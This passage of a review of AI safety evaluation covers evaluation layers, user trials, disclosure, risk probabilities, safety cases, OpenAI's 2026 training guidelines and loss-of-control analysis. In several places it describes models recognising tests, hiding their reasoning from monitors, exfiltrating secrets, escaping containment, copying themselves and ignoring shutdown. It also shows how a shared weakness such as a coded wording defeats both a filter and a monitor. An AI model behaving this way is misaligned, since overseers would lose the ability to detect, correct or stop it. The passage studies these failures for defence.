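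They left out most of Leveson's method, including drawing a control structure, deriving safety constraints and searching for unsafe control actions. They define an "AI system" as a trained model together with any filters, which makes the user part of its context. Leveson would include the user in the system, so an analyst would have to ask what the user knows and can do.

The difference matters at the invented hospital, where pharmacists caught a smaller share of errors once they had more drafts to check. An evaluator working at the human interaction layer could measure the decline. But the three layers would not direct the evaluator to the managers who had raised the number of drafts, or to the missing feedback that led them to do so. The hospital would need another method to decide what to change, because the framework only helps evaluators decide what to measure.

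Weidinger and colleagues want results to reach the people in charge early enough to affect their decisions, and want organisations to be able to delay, stop or suspend the deployment of a system. They also assign each layer to whoever is best placed to evaluate it. An engineer could build a control structure from these recommendations, but would first have to specify who can give orders to whom. For example, a government that found that trust in the media was falling might have no means of making a developer respond.

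### The survey of 2023

The paper surveys existing evaluations, covering every relevant one that its authors and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. It includes an evaluation only if somebody had applied it to a generative AI system and published the result. It sorts the evaluations by type of harm, by layer and by whether the system produced text, images, audio or video.

Three quarters of the evaluations tested text, four tested audio, and none tested video. Even the best-covered harms, representation harms such as stereotyping, had large gaps in coverage. Of their 83 evaluations, 60 covered only text, and about one in six concerned the association of gender with occupations.

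Researchers often tested that association partly because they reuse old tests. Winogender and WinoBias began as benchmarks for working out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later used them as general tests of bias in large language models, and the same idea then shaped tests of image generators. Weidinger and colleagues observe that reuse is most common when developers have tight deadlines.

Most evaluations addressed the capability layer. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) also found that the field focused on models. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper's finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations took account of human interaction with AI and fewer than 10% considered broader context.

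These counts probably understate how much people knew about users. Companies test products on users without publishing the results, and the survey excluded studies of people using other kinds of AI. The counts also give a benchmark assembled in a few weeks the same weight as a year's fieldwork in a hospital. But the imbalance is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

### Testing inside Google DeepMind

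About six months after the framework appeared, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) described how Google DeepMind tested the safety of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. This testing still took place mainly at the capability layer. Staff mostly used fixed benchmarks that a program could grade, such as BBQ, which tests for bias with multiple-choice questions. Human testers also tried to provoke unsafe answers and changed their approach as a conversation developed.

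The 2024 report repeats the argument for studying users, for example to learn whether they believe a model's false information or notice the error. The staff were adding methods that could answer such questions, and they cite experiments at several leading laboratories as evidence that this is feasible. The report gives no results from such experiments on Gemini.

They did follow another recommendation in the 2023 paper, to separate two uses of testing. The people building a model use development evaluations to check whether it is improving. Assurance evaluations inform the release decision and use prompts the development team has not seen. Otherwise the team could improve the score without making the model safer, a problem known as Goodhart's law. This similarity is weak evidence that the framework changed anything, because the 2023 paper already called the separation good practice and some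 of the same people worked on both documents.

The company's review councils had a clearer effect on research. When they examined early multimodal models, they saw that existing methods were poor at detecting bias across combinations of images, video and text. Researchers then adopted or developed new tests. This changed what they measured, but the report does not link any decision about Gemini's release to evidence from the two outer layers.

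### Learning from drugs and cars

In 2025, Weidinger and colleagues worked with researchers from universities and other AI companies to learn from how older industries test their products. They cite Dobbe and the earlier work on STPA, but their main examples come from medicine and cars.

One of these examples has what Leveson would call a controller with feedback and a control action, which the three layers lack. After the release of COVID-19 vaccines, an American database of adverse events helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Health authorities issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the most affected group. Nobody needed to predict this effect before release, because doctors and patients could report it and an authority could act on the reports.

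The 2025 paper also recommends using evidence from real use to improve pre-release tests. Suppose a model's code passes developers' tests of whether it works, but users often misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. The developers could then add a test of how readable the code is, so that an inexpensive capability test covers a problem that only a study of users had revealed.

Weidinger and colleagues argue that such evaluation needs public institutions as well as better methods. They mention two government efforts, which they describe as nascent: Inspect, a testing platform from the UK AI Safety Institute, and a pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

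### Trials with human participants

Two studies from 2026 measured people's performance instead of a model's answers. In February, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who could not. A benchmark can show that a model answers questions about laboratory work correctly, but not that a beginner who reads the answers will succeed in the laboratory.

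The result does not rule out that AI helps beginners. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly four people succeeded in one and five in the other. With so few successes, a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence of what a novice could do with a newer one.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers would be, because people had to act on what they had heard. But a trial of this kind measures effects on individuals, so a government cannot use it to predict what would happen to an election in which every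 party used such a system.

Both studies belong at the human interaction layer, but the framework did not necessarily inspire them. Randomised trials have a long history in medicine and psychology. Weidinger and colleagues themselves cited experiments on AI-generated political messages in 2023, so this kind of work predates the framework.

### What developers report

Outside researchers need access to a model to run trials like these. For other questions, they need information that only the company holds. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined how much developers disclose. They collected 186 reports that developers had issued with new models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the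 working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

A score of 0 meant that the source reported nothing, and a score of 3 meant that it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers gathered the sources. They searched for outside papers on each subject, so they were unlikely to find papers that didn't cover it, but they counted developers' reports whether or not they covered it.

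The changes over time are more informative because they compare developers with developers. Developers once reported environmental costs but largely stopped. The average score in this category fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues also found a decline in reporting on bias, though a less steady one. The average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rose to 1.09 in the third.

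Interviews with ten people from organisations that develop models suggest some reasons for the decline in the published reports. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said that bias had become something to downplay in the current political climate. Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they do not want to look bad. Ten people cannot represent the industry, though their accounts fit the decline.

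Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society and looked only at properties that a developer can assess without knowing how anyone will use the model, so their study does not update the earlier count by layer. They also scored how fully a source described an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. Their results therefore suggest that reporting was thin even at the layer where most evaluation work takes place.

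They also show a weakness in the division of labour that Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023. Outside groups were supposed to evaluate effects on society and the environment, but to estimate a model's emissions, they need to know how much computing it used and where. One interviewee said that some computing providers will not disclose even a data centre's postcode. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders could do little to fill that gap. In a control structure, this would appear as missing feedback from the developer to the people responsible for checking.

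### Cost and speed

Even automated testing is expensive. According to the 2025 paper on evaluation science, running the HELM benchmarks once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Studies of people also require recruitment, ethical review and researchers who know how to design experiments, so a developer who wants a result every few days will choose the benchmark.

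Weidinger and colleagues accept a trade-off between cost and realism. They recommend combining quick tests, which can guide developers' daily work, with slower studies, which can inform larger decisions. Many companies already employ researchers who study users to improve products, and those researchers could also study risks.

This answers the objection about cost better than the one about speed. By the time researchers have recruited participants, run a trial and published it, developers may have replaced the model. Evaluators also face Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change early on, when people know least about its effects. Weidinger and colleagues reply that developers can update software after release. They also favour experiments on general mechanisms, such as why people trust an AI system too much, because the findings may still apply after a particular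 model is replaced.

Small effects make human studies more expensive still. Suppose that 10% of people believe a certain falsehood, and that using a chatbot raises this to 11%. If ten million people use the chatbot, another 100,000 come to believe the falsehood. The number of participants needed in each group to detect such a change is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

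Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, and the constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. For proportions of 10% and 11%, the formula requires about 14,700 people in each group. A laboratory experiment with a few hundred people would almost certainly miss this difference. Weidinger and colleagues suggest monitoring real use when effects are this small, but monitoring alone rarely shows what caused a change.

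### Finding the cause of a change in society

That difficulty is greatest at the systemic layer. If trust in the news falls after millions of people start using chatbots, the cause may be the chatbots, an election, social media or the news itself. A pilot in one institution is easier to interpret, but its results may not hold elsewhere. For example, a company that adopts AI early may gain an advantage that disappears once its competitors adopt it too.

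Weidinger and colleagues suggest looking for natural experiments, in which a policy change or a difference in access affects some people and not others. The Stack Overflow study used such a difference. Natural experiments are rare, and their evidence comes after the harm has begun. Forecasts come earlier but rely on assumptions. An economist may forecast that AI can do half the tasks in a job without knowing whether the worker will become more productive or lose the job.

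System safety offers a partial workaround that the 2023 framework does not use. An engineer can require a barrier between two dangerous chemicals without measuring how many explosions it will prevent. Similarly, a news agency could require an editor to confirm the origin of any picture of an attack before publishing it. The agency can justify this rule with a plausible account of how a fake could get through, which the Pentagon image supplies, without estimating how much AI has reduced public trust. This approach works when a harm has an identifiable path and someone can block it, but it helps less with a gradual loss of trust that has many causes.

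### Whose values the measures contain

Every evaluator has to decide which harms to consider, how to measure them and which results are acceptable. Poor choices can go unnoticed in a benchmark. For example, one test of harmful stereotypes counted associations between pairs of words. Critics found that the pairs included "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could lose points for a harmless association.

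Weidinger and colleagues agree that no evaluation is neutral. They want evaluators to document their choices, and want expert groups, democratic institutions or affected communities to help set the standards. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat evaluation as a measurement problem like those in the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure contested concepts. They argue that this approach lets people with different perspectives take part in debates about what a concept means. Someone who has experienced discrimination, for example, may have much to contribute to its definition without knowing how to build a benchmark.

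However, participation takes people's time, and evaluators may have to record their ethnicity or sexual orientation to check whether a system works equally well for different groups. Some communities may reasonably prefer to be left out if inclusion means surveillance. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge these problems and conclude that some things should remain unmeasured.

Whether a test result is acceptable also depends on how the system is used. A false statement matters more in a news service than in a tool for writing fiction, so evaluators can run the same test on both and apply different limits. Evaluators cannot work out those limits from the test itself. If a news service answers one question in a thousand falsely, its owner, its readers and the people it misdescribes may disagree about whether that is good enough, and only the owner can change the service.

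## Risk probabilities and safety cases for frontier AI

Even after a good evaluation, someone has to decide whether the results justify using the system. AI researchers have adapted two tools for this decision from older engineering industries and applied them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, an analyst assigns probabilities to chains of events that end in harm. In a *safety case*, a developer argues from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Leveson criticises probabilistic risk assessments because nobody can know the probabilities they require, and safety cases because people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook signs that it isn't.

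### Multiplying the chances of failure

Nuclear engineers established probabilistic risk assessment in the 1970s. The analyst takes an event that could lead to harm, lists the safeguards that should stop it, and estimates how often each one fails. Analysts often use a fault tree, starting from a known hazard and working down to the combinations of failures that could cause it (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*).

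Suppose that an AI company has a filter that blocks dangerous requests and a monitor that checks the model's answers. Each misses 1% of dangerous cases. If the failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same case is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

Now suppose that the company built both safeguards from the same language model, and that a certain coded wording, found in 0.5% of dangerous cases, defeats them both. Let *c* be the share of cases with this common cause, and *q* the chance that each safeguard fails in the remaining cases. Then

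P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q²

If each safeguard still fails 1% of the time overall, *q* is also about 0.5%, and both fail in just over 0.5% of cases, which is 50 times the first answer.

| | Independent failures | Common cause in 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two safeguards | 100 in a million | About 5,000 in a million |
| Three safeguards | 1 in a million | About 5,000 in a million |

Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk, while halving the number of cases with the coded wording would halve it. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this, because each would still have a failure rate of 1%.

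McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, think searching for common causes could help in judging the guardrails on AI models. They also apply it to the dangerous capabilities that Google DeepMind tracks, which in 2024 included autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to speed up AI research. The last could be a common cause of the other three, since a model that accelerates research might speed up the development of all three at once.

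### Estimates for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) sets out a general procedure. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and estimate the harm's likelihood and severity. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a software tool combines the estimates into a "risk report card". Many of these harms have no historical data, so the estimates depend heavily on the assessors' judgement.

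SaferAI, a French non-profit, produced more specific estimates in 2025 with nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts, and language models standing in for experts, related these quantities to AI systems' scores on two hacking benchmarks. The results indicated that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and extends them to more targets, though the mechanism differed between types of attack.

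Some invented figures illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts by each group in a year | 5 | 10 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks in a year | 20 | 90 |

No single factor more than doubles, but the number of successful attacks becomes four and a half times as large. Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the three estimates with AI could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true number of successful attacks could be from 11 to 720, and the bottom of that range is below the figure without AI.

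SaferAI's researchers used simulation to handle uncertainty. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range that the experts consider plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Extreme results are rare because the errors are seldom all in the same direction. But this again assumes that the errors are independent. Experts who have read the same few reports may overestimate every factor, and so may language models with similar training data.

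### Whether anyone can know the probabilities

Engineers have records of how often valves and relays break. Leveson objects that no such records exist for design errors, which are not random events. A value received during the first Ariane 5 flight shut down both guidance computers and would have done so every time, so a failure rate for either would have been of little use. Analysts may leave out causes they can't quantify, such as flawed software and poor management, or invent numbers for them. Dobbe adopted this objection as the third of his seven lessons.

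Engineers who work on dependable software can ask how often a program will fail in use, even if it always fails on a certain input, because the inputs arrive unpredictably. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, express limits on this failure rate as, for example, no more than one failure in a million demands.

The answer is sound, but the failure rate it gives applies only to one particular use. The guidance software that failed on Ariane 5 had worked on Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced the value that caused the failure. With AI models, some users also deliberately search for wording that gets past a filter and share what they find. Once they succeed, a failure rate measured on ordinary requests may be far too low.

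A more practical reply is that decisions require estimates. A company that releases a model has judged the risk low enough, whether or not anyone wrote down a number, and outsiders can dispute a written number more easily. Comparisons can also be accurate when the absolute figures are not. In the cyberattack example, if the experts had doubled the true number of attacker groups both with and without AI, the totals would be wrong, but AI would still multiply the attacks by 4.5. Leveson's objection is therefore stronger against using a single figure to declare a model safe than against using the method to compare remedies.

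But developers do want such figures. McDermid and colleagues discuss a level of protection in Google DeepMind's framework that calls for a safety case to keep the number of incidents below a set limit. They point out that for the most severe harms, any number above zero is highly undesirable. They suggest counting how often a safeguard had to intervene, assuming that several safeguards would have to fail before anyone was harmed. Developers could count these events, but they would need to know how often the safeguards fail together to infer the risk of a catastrophe.

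Other thresholds measure capability rather than risk. In late 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before their models cross a set capability threshold. According to the Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026), OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model's perplexity is also the same whether it runs in a sealed laboratory or has access to the internet.

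Heidy Khlaaf had warned against this kind of confusion in *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (2023), written for Trail of Bits. She argued that AI researchers change the meaning of established safety engineering terms. In particular, they often equate safety with alignment, so a model counts as safe if it does what its developers intended. An engineer also has to ask whether the intended behavior could hurt anyone. Similarly, McDermid and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's critical capability levels are neither hazards nor failure modes in the engineering sense. For example, an ability to run many copies of itself might help a model evade control, search for signs of cancer or produce pictures of cats.

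### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts. The *claim* is that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use under specific conditions. The *evidence* consists of test results, analyses and records. The *argument* is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones that are easier to check. Regulators in several industries, including railways, require a safety case before they approve a system.

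The invented hospital with the AI assistant might write one like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The assistant is acceptably safe for drafting instructions for 40 listed drugs, at up to 200 drafts a day for each pharmacist |
| Argument | Wrong instructions are rare because the assistant makes few errors and pharmacists catch most of them |
| First smaller claim | At most 1% of drafts contain an error |
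| Evidence | A comparison of 5,000 drafts with those of senior pharmacists |
| Second smaller claim | Pharmacists catch at least 90% of errors |
| Evidence | A month's trial with errors planted in the drafts |

The limit of 200 drafts is part of the claim. When the managers raise the number to 1,000, the evidence about pharmacists no longer applies, and the hospital needs a new case even though the software is the same. The two smaller claims together allow up to one wrong instruction in every 1,000 drafts, and the table gives no reason why patients should accept that rate.

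In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) set out four kinds of argument that a developer could make about an advanced model. They expected developers to need different kinds as models became more powerful.

| Argument | What the developer claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | A user gets more out of the model than the testers did |
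| Control | Existing safeguards would prevent one | The model or a user gets past the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but will not | The model behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Deference | Trusted AI advisers judge the model to be safe | The advisers share the model's faults |

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues argued for using safety cases in both company policy and regulation. They said developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the systems do not pose unacceptable risk. This wording leaves open who decides what is unacceptable. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), Anthropic made a related commitment in its safety policy, promising an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and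 explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their collaborators wrote detailed examples of safety cases. A 2024 template shows how a developer could argue that a model is unable to give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The developer describes how the model could assist an attack, chooses test tasks that represent the difficult steps, and bases the argument on the model's failures at them. In a 2025 sketch of a control argument by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, a company uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that the agent will not smuggle out secret information. A team of testers builds a version of the agent that tries to do so, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop that version. The argument depends on whether the testers brought out the agent's full ability, whether the safeguards work as well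 in real use, and whether the company extrapolated cautiously from the test. None of these documents establishes that an actual model is safe.

### Why testing is not enough

Most of the evidence in these sketches comes from tests. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing on its own cannot justify very high confidence, and simple arithmetic supports them. If a system fails with probability *p* on each demand, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than *p*, testers need enough successes in a row to bring that chance down to 5%, which gives

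n ≈ 3 / p

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers of critical computer systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. They reach this target by combining tests with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider currently infeasible for machine learning.

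Running three million prompts through a language model is much cheaper than arranging three million flights, so the number of tests is a smaller obstacle for AI than for aircraft. Making the tests resemble real use is harder. Testing a model on three million harmless questions doesn't show how it would respond to the one user who is trying to make a weapon. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

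Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend placing as little trust as possible in the AI component. Simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered, should monitor it and intervene when it breaks a rule. A monitor may itself need AI, for example to recognise pedestrians, and could then miss the same pedestrian as the component it monitors. The remedies they examine include making the components different from one another and restricting each to narrow conditions. They also recommend planning for recovery where failures are tolerable, but caution that nobody can rely on recovering from an existential catastrophe.

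Bloomfield and Rushby's approach fits control best among the four arguments that Clymer and colleagues list. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe the opposite approach, in which developers base their safety claims on careful training and testing of the model itself, and they accept that both have merit. But a developer who relies on the model itself to behave well needs evidence about its inner workings that testing alone does not provide.

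### Arguing that a system is safe

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He also found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing safety arguments and little of it making the system safe.

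In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argued that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people who have to argue for a conclusion look for evidence in its favour and discount the rest. She feared that regulators who read such an argument would adopt the same outlook instead of challenging it. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is *unsafe*, as they do in STPA. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work better than other ways of certifying a system.

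Some specialists in assurance, the study of how to justify confidence in a system, agree with much of this. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case without confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept the risk of bias as a credible criticism, but reject other objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project.

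Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, was less convinced. In the 2014 thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, he asked why the bias did not also affect the engineers who check designs for the American aviation regulator. Another message on the list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, observed that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and reported no systematic bias among assessors of safety cases. These are professional impressions, not studies, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 later weakened the comparison by showing that checks in civil aviation had failed too. But those failures also suggest that the bias does not come only from the safety-case format, and that a regulator who abolished safety cases would still have to deal with it.

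The main remedy in the assurance literature is to look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. There are three kinds, and the hospital's safety case could face all of them:

- A defeater may contradict the claim. For example, a ward reports that several patients received wrong doses last month.
- It may discredit the evidence. The pharmacists in the trial knew about the planted errors and read more carefully than usual.
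- It may break the link between evidence and claim. The planted errors were tenfold overdoses, which are easier to spot than the assistant's usual mistakes.

Whoever writes the safety case has to answer each defeater, for example with a new test, withdraw the claim, or admit the remaining doubt. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* likewise proposes that engineers look for ways a system may be unsafe and use what they find to change its design. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators also consider a "risk case" against the system, as a court hears both sides.

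This brings the two camps closer together. An analyst could use STPA to find defeaters, and a safety case would record how the developer dealt with them. A hazard analysis cannot fully replace the safety case, because it produces a list of dangers and requirements, and someone must still justify the decision to go ahead. Leveson's criticism still applies if the people who want approval also choose which doubts to consider.

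Some researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case by giving each claim a probability and combining the probabilities. This raises the same difficulties as probabilistic risk assessment. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these techniques usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical study.

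### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wanted to require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) and the Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) describe the guidelines in detail.

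| Subject | What the guidelines call for |
|---|---|
| Training | Repair tasks that reward cheating, track whether the model recognises tests, and keep its written reasoning hidden from automatic graders |
| Containment | Strengthen the sealed environment in which the model runs, have models try to escape from it, and store records so that nobody can alter them |
| Monitoring | Watch for known kinds of misbehaviour, and pause the run automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time |
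| Approval | Have another member of staff write a dissent, and give each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, a veto |
| Incidents | Investigate the causes of serious misbehaviour and publish the findings |

Whoever writes the dissent looks for defeaters, or holes in the argument, and gives a separate assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The plan also requires the company to prepare to stop all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, invalidates the case. In Leveson's terms, the reviewers have both feedback and a control action. But they all work for OpenAI and share its interest in finishing the run.

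In one respect, a training run suits a safety case better than a finished general-purpose model does. The developer can describe the conditions precisely because the run takes place on known computers and is supervised by known staff. But the guidelines do not cover later use of the model, either inside the company or by the public.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), welcomed the guidelines as far better than current practice. But he doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worried about relying on a list of known risks. A developer who completed every item would still have to argue that nothing important is missing.

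The developer would also have to show that the safeguards do not fail together. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI described several layers of protection, designed so that others could help if one failed. Its monitoring depends partly on models writing out their reasoning, including any intention to cheat. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found models harder to monitor as they become more capable. If a model both hid its reasoning and recognised tests, the monitors would miss its misbehaviour and the alignment tests would give false reassurance. Multiplying the failure rates of those two layers would then wrongly treat their failures as independent, as in the example of the filter and the monitor.

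OpenAI said in the November post that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. No complete safety case for any of its training runs appears to have become public by the end of that month, so outsiders can judge the process OpenAI describes but not the resulting arguments.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Transluce, will receive safety case documentation while it examines the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

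Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals could make colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. According to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The public evidence does not settle the dispute, but the dispute matters for the written dissents, which are useful only if their authors feel free to be blunt. Transluce's first assessment, planned for six weeks, will not fully open the process to the public either, since Transluce may not publish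 results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

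## Hazard analysis applied to loss of control over AI

Leveson's method seems well suited to analyzing loss of control over AI, since her theory explains every accident as a failure of control. However, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists system safety assessment and loss-of-control risk assessment as separate topics. Two papers from 2025 and an essay from 2026 try to combine the two.

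People use "loss of control" to describe very different events, from a powerful AI system suddenly escaping to society slowly becoming more dependent on AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares several definitions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. If a model ignored a shutdown command until staff cut the power an hour later, the event could meet the first definition but not the second.

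Researchers also disagree about whether loss of control is a hazard or a loss. Most treat it as a dangerous state that may lead to harm, which makes it a hazard in Leveson's sense. Francesca Gomez, whom Barrett and colleagues cite, counts it as a harm in itself. Leveson's method allows either, because stakeholders choose what counts as a loss. An analyst who calls it a hazard has to explain what harm would follow, and others can then check that explanation.

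### Two meanings of "control"

In Leveson's work, control means any constraint on behaviour, such as a law, a budget, a command or a pressure valve. The research field called "AI control" uses the word more narrowly. *Announcing ControlConf 2026* describes the field as the study of safeguards that work even when AI models are trying to undermine them.

At the invented hospital, managers might instruct the assistant never to draft medication instructions for children. This instruction is control in Leveson's sense, but it works only if the assistant complies. If the hospital's software never gives the assistant a child's record, the restriction depends much less on the assistant's compliance, so it could also form part of an AI control scheme. A regulator's power to fine the hospital is also control in Leveson's sense, but it is not a safeguard on the model.

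"Loss of control" changes meaning in the same way. Barrett and colleagues write that control has been lost when a controlled system violates its safety constraints. By that standard, the Mars Polar Lander's failure was a loss of control, and so is every wrong dose at the hospital. Few of the failures an STPA identifies would leave people permanently unable to correct or stop an AI system, so an analyst interested in catastrophe still has to work out which ones could.

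### Sensing, understanding, deciding and acting

Oliver Sourbut of the Future of Life Foundation modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. He and his colleagues used one of Leveson's diagrams as a starting point for some of that work. *Engineering a Safer World: Risk Modelling* (2026), his essay named after her book, explains the approach. It closely matches the talk he gave at the Technical AI Safety Conference in Oxford in May 2026.

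Sourbut asks whether a controller can sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act on the decision. These questions closely follow the four conditions that Leveson takes from control theory, except that he replaces her condition about goals with a question about decisions. The change is useful for analysing institutions, because a regulator can have a clear goal and still not pursue it.

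| Function | Controller | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A company that runs an AI agent | False logs hide what the agent has done |
| Understanding | A regulator | It has too few staff to analyse new systems and look ahead |
| Deciding | A regulator | Lobbying persuades it not to use powers it already has |
| Acting | Society | The public has lost the economic or political power to apply pressure |

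None of these failures requires a disobedient AI system, though such a system could contribute to all of them. A single event can also damage more than one function. If an agent copied itself to computers outside the company, the company could not see what the copies did, and society would find it harder to stop them.

Sourbut advises analysts to "think up the chain" from the agent and its user to the teams that build and monitor it, the company's leaders, and regulators, courts and insurers. Leveson would prefer that companies take responsibility for safety, but she expects governments to step in when companies will not. She also warns that new standards are slow to arrive, which Sourbut considers especially harmful for AI because the technology changes so quickly.

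On his account, loss of control is usually a process that begins with a breach at one level and escalates, perhaps through a careless release, a court ruling or a missed chance to pass a law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* also describes it as gradual. In its example, a model first withholds information, then misleads people, then acts against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time. If this is right, people have a chance to notice the early stages, though a process that starts slowly could still end too fast for anyone to respond.

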